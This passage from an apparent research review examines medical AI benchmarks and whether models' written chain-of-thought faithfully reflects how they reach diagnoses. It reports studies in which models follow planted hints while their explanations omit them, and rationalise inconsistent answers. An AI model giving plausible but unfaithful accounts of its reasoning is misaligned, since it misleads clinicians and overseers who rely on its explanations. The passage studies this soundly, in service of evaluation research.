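The experts' reference reasoning can also be wrong, so a model is sometimes right to depart from it. Bassett and colleagues asked senior specialists to review the 20 cases on which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 out of 5 against the senior specialists' diagnoses, while the original specialists scored 2.57. The senior specialists had seen both sides' diagnoses, and the cases were unusually disputed, so the result is weak evidence about typical cases.

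For patients, the outcome usually matters most. If the woman with the embolism gets the right drug at the right dose, a poor explanation does her no harm. A hospital should probably choose a model that is right 95% of the time with clumsy explanations over one that is right 80% of the time with elegant ones. This argument works only if the 95% holds for the hospital's own patients, including those who differ slightly from textbook cases. It is also weaker when a doctor has to decide whether to accept the model's advice, because the doctor sees the explanation before knowing the outcome.

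### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful experiment would test whether reasoning scores predict later mistakes. Researchers could collect models' right answers to a set of cases, have clinicians grade the reasoning behind each one, then change a decisive fact in every case and test the models again. If the models failed more often on cases where their original reasoning was poor, reasoning scores would help predict mistakes that accuracy on the original cases does not. If they failed equally often whether the original reasoning was good or poor, there would be less reason to pay for grading it.

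MamaBench has suitable pairs of cases, but Adewuyi and colleagues graded only the diagnoses. Ajmal and colleagues graded the reasoning but removed clues instead of changing the correct diagnosis.

Doctors should also take the same tests. If they often failed Rao and colleagues' differential questions under the same strict scoring, the questions or the scoring would be at fault. If they did much better than the models, there would be a far stronger case that models have a specific weakness. The doctors would have to write out their reasoning in full, because otherwise the models would gain points simply for writing more.

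Researchers could test whether explanations affect patient care by giving doctors the same correct diagnosis, randomly paired with a sound or a flawed explanation, and recording the tests and treatments they choose. They should also include cases in which the model's diagnosis is wrong, since a persuasive explanation may do the most harm there. These experiments would not show whether the written steps produced the model's answer. Testing that requires changing the reasoning or the inputs and checking how the answer changes.

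## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer, and *plausible* if readers find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that plausible but unfaithful reasoning may be the most dangerous kind.

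Faithfulness also differs from factuality and completeness, which MedR-Bench scores. Suppose a model diagnoses the breathless woman's embolism only because many exam questions in its training data paired a knee replacement with an embolism. It then writes that her calf is swollen, her oxygen is low and her X-ray is clear. All of this is true and may cover every step of the reference reasoning, but the explanation is unfaithful because those findings had no effect on the answer. Another model might write that breathlessness after surgery is always an embolism, which is false but could be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

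Medical researchers often assume that a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, reflects the model's internal computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought. The central claims of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%) depended on this assumption, compared with 22% of all the papers.

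### Why reading the text is not enough

If two models write identical explanations but only one used the swollen calf to reach its answer, a grader who sees only the text must give both the same score, however much medicine the grader knows. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who already understood how a model worked would not need its explanation. They conclude that human ratings measure how plausible an explanation is. Comparing the text with an expert's reasoning doesn't help, because the expert's reasoning shows only how the model should have reached the answer.

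For the same reason, Bassett and colleagues can't use their reasoning scores to rule out pattern matching. A model could match a pattern and then write a textbook justification for its answer.

No explanation is likely to be perfectly faithful. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so researchers can always find cases where the explanation and the computation differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or type of input, instead of declaring them faithful or unfaithful. For example, a model's explanations might be reliable enough for kidney-function calculations but not for choosing between rare diseases.

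### Changing something and asking again

To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene:

1. They give the model a case and record its reasoning and answer.
2. They change one thing in the reasoning or the case.
3. They have the model answer again and compare the two answers.

Suppose a model diagnoses the woman's embolism in three steps: surgery raises the risk of a clot, the swollen calf suggests one in the leg, and the clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely. Here are three tests with invented results.

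| Test | Change | New answer | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a step | Delete the sentence about the calf from the reasoning | Embolism | The answer did not depend on that sentence alone |
| Insert an error | Change the last step to "the X-ray shows pneumonia" | Embolism | The model ignored the step or corrected it without saying so |
| Add a biasing cue | Add "a colleague thinks this is pneumonia" to the case | Pneumonia, with no mention of the colleague | The explanation leaves out something that changed the answer |

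The third result is the most informative, because the researcher knows what changed the answer and can see that the explanation omits it. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation might not mention the colleague but still accurately describe the other evidence the model used.

The first two tests are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe models that make an arithmetic mistake in one step and use the right number in a later one without mentioning the correction. They also warn that edited reasoning may differ from anything the model would write. If the answer changes, the unusual text may have caused it rather than the missing step.

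### From planted cues to ordinary questions

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential cue test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations gave reasons for the chosen answer without mentioning the pattern.

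These cues were artificial, so the result did not show whether models also write unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), using 4,834 pairs of non-medical questions. The questions in each pair made the same comparison in opposite directions, so a model that answered "no" to both had to be wrong on one of them.

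In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it apparently changed its standard to keep the same answer, giving the reason that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

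The share of pairs with this kind of inconsistency ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. A pair counted only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors fitted a wider bias towards "yes" or "no". Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls. They also say that passing their test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

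### A test on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quoted the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. They called a step causal if the answer changed:

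share of causal steps = steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ all steps

For each model, this averaged between 10% and 12% across the questions. The researchers removed evidence from the question, not sentences from the model's reasoning, so the result shows how much each answer depended on the quoted words.

Afolabi and colleagues also found that blanking out evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT-5). They see this as a likely sign that the models produced reasons to fit answers they had already reached. But ChatGPT-5 initially got only eight questions wrong, and a model with low confidence in an answer may change it after almost any edit.

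The cue tests gave clearer results. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time, and accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, but ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's never did. The models had only two to four sentences to explain themselves, and the software that searched for mentions may have missed subtle ones. Still, a doctor would not have known from most of these explanations that the hint had decided the answer. Mentioning the hint didn't make Claude any less likely to follow it.

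The cue that misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 had little effect on the newer models. After three examples in which the right answer was B, they wrongly chose B 1–2% of the time.

### Why removing one step proves little

One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections", and the next sentence says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. Blanking out the quoted phrase removes almost no information. If the model's answer then stays the same, the infections may have been irrelevant to it, or the model may have read about them in the next sentence.

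The same problem arises when two different findings support the same diagnosis. Suppose a model can diagnose the woman's embolism from either the swollen calf or the low oxygen with a clear X-ray. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as causal, although removing both would change it. Testing every combination of steps would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 31 for five steps to 2,047 for eleven.

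In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from each model's reasoning. On MedQA, this changed the answer less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. In their example, the last of Claude's eleven steps names the diagnosis, so the model can still copy the answer from that step when a different one is removed.

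Basu and Chakraborty interpret rates near zero as a sign that the reasoning is decorative. They reject redundancy as an explanation because, by their formula, GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on a non-medical task would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. The formula is wrong, because the calf and oxygen example has a rate of zero with only two routes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 90% of individual steps in mathematics could be deleted without changing the answer, and interpreted this as redundancy.

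In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, six models each cited clinical concepts as the basis for their answers to 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 39.8% for wrong answers and 21.2% for right ones, a difference the researchers call a "correctness paradox". A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more easily.

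Some of those changes may also have been random. When asked the same unedited question repeatedly, OpenBioLLM gave the same answer 73% of the time, so a 28% rate of change after edits may show little about the concepts' effect on its answers. Randomness is a less likely explanation for MedGemma, which was 96% consistent but changed its answer after 23% of removals. Researchers should repeat the unedited question as a control and count only the changes above that baseline rate.

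### Does the reasoning follow the facts?

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined both the reasoning and the answers of 14 models, mostly small ones, on four medical benchmarks with fixed answers. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug.

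After edits to severity, negation, age or sex, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the change 72.9% of the time. However, two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good explanation may also leave out a change of age that doesn't affect treatment. The mountain sickness example is worse, because the explanation describes a different illness from the one in the question.

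A low score on this measure isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest, at 26%, but answered only 24% of the original questions correctly and often changed its answers after edits.

Xu and colleagues also corrupted the models' reasoning and had the models continue from the altered text. Accuracy barely changed, but the models could still see the original question and work out the answer again. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had not improved accuracy on these questions, so they may be a poor test of whether models use what they write.

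Another approach is to compare explanations of nearly identical cases. In *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues changed only the patient's pronouns. GPT-4.1's explanations remained similar overall, but the risk factors it cited and the order of its differential sometimes changed even when the diagnosis did not. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also found inconsistent reasoning across clinically similar cases. Such differences are a reason to suspect that the explanations don't show how the model reached its answers, but a model can word its explanation differently each time it answers the same question.

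### The missing test on open-ended cases

All the tests of models on medical questions that removed evidence or reasoning steps used questions with fixed answers. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found no such tests of free-text clinical reasoning and proposed extending the method to differential diagnoses. Researchers would then have to decide whether a reworded or reordered list of diagnoses counts as a different answer, so they would face the same grading problems as in other open-ended tasks.

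*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) comes close to testing whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Models produced differential diagnoses for 61 cases with correct input from a clinician, misleading input, or none. The researchers measured whether the right diagnosis appeared on the list and whether it came first. To test the reasoning, they would also need to check whether the models' explanations mentioned the clinician's input when it changed the list.

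Written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult cases than on exam questions. Barez and colleagues discuss the argument that models need to write out intermediate steps to solve complex problems, which would make the text part of the computation. They add that a model may rely on its written text to reason in some contexts but not in others, so researchers should test faithfulness on each task.

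### What a grade for reasoning can establish

Graders can still judge whether a clinician could check the written argument, even if they don't know how the model reached its answer. They can check whether each statement about the patient matches the record, whether the medical claims are true, and whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, if a colleague's remark pushed the model towards pneumonia, the doctor may never learn of it, but she can see that a clear X-ray counts against the diagnosis.

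Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful but helps the doctor verify the diagnosis. They warn that it may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

Some readers can check an argument better than others. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy and Gemini 3.49, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally on trustworthiness and the other qualities they judged. A patient reading an explanation alone may therefore miss errors that a doctor would catch.

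Even doctors find it easier to check a false statement than to notice missing evidence. An argument for pneumonia could contain only true statements and still leave out a normal chest X-ray. A rubric can therefore require the response to include the strongest evidence against its diagnosis, which the doctor can then look up in the record.
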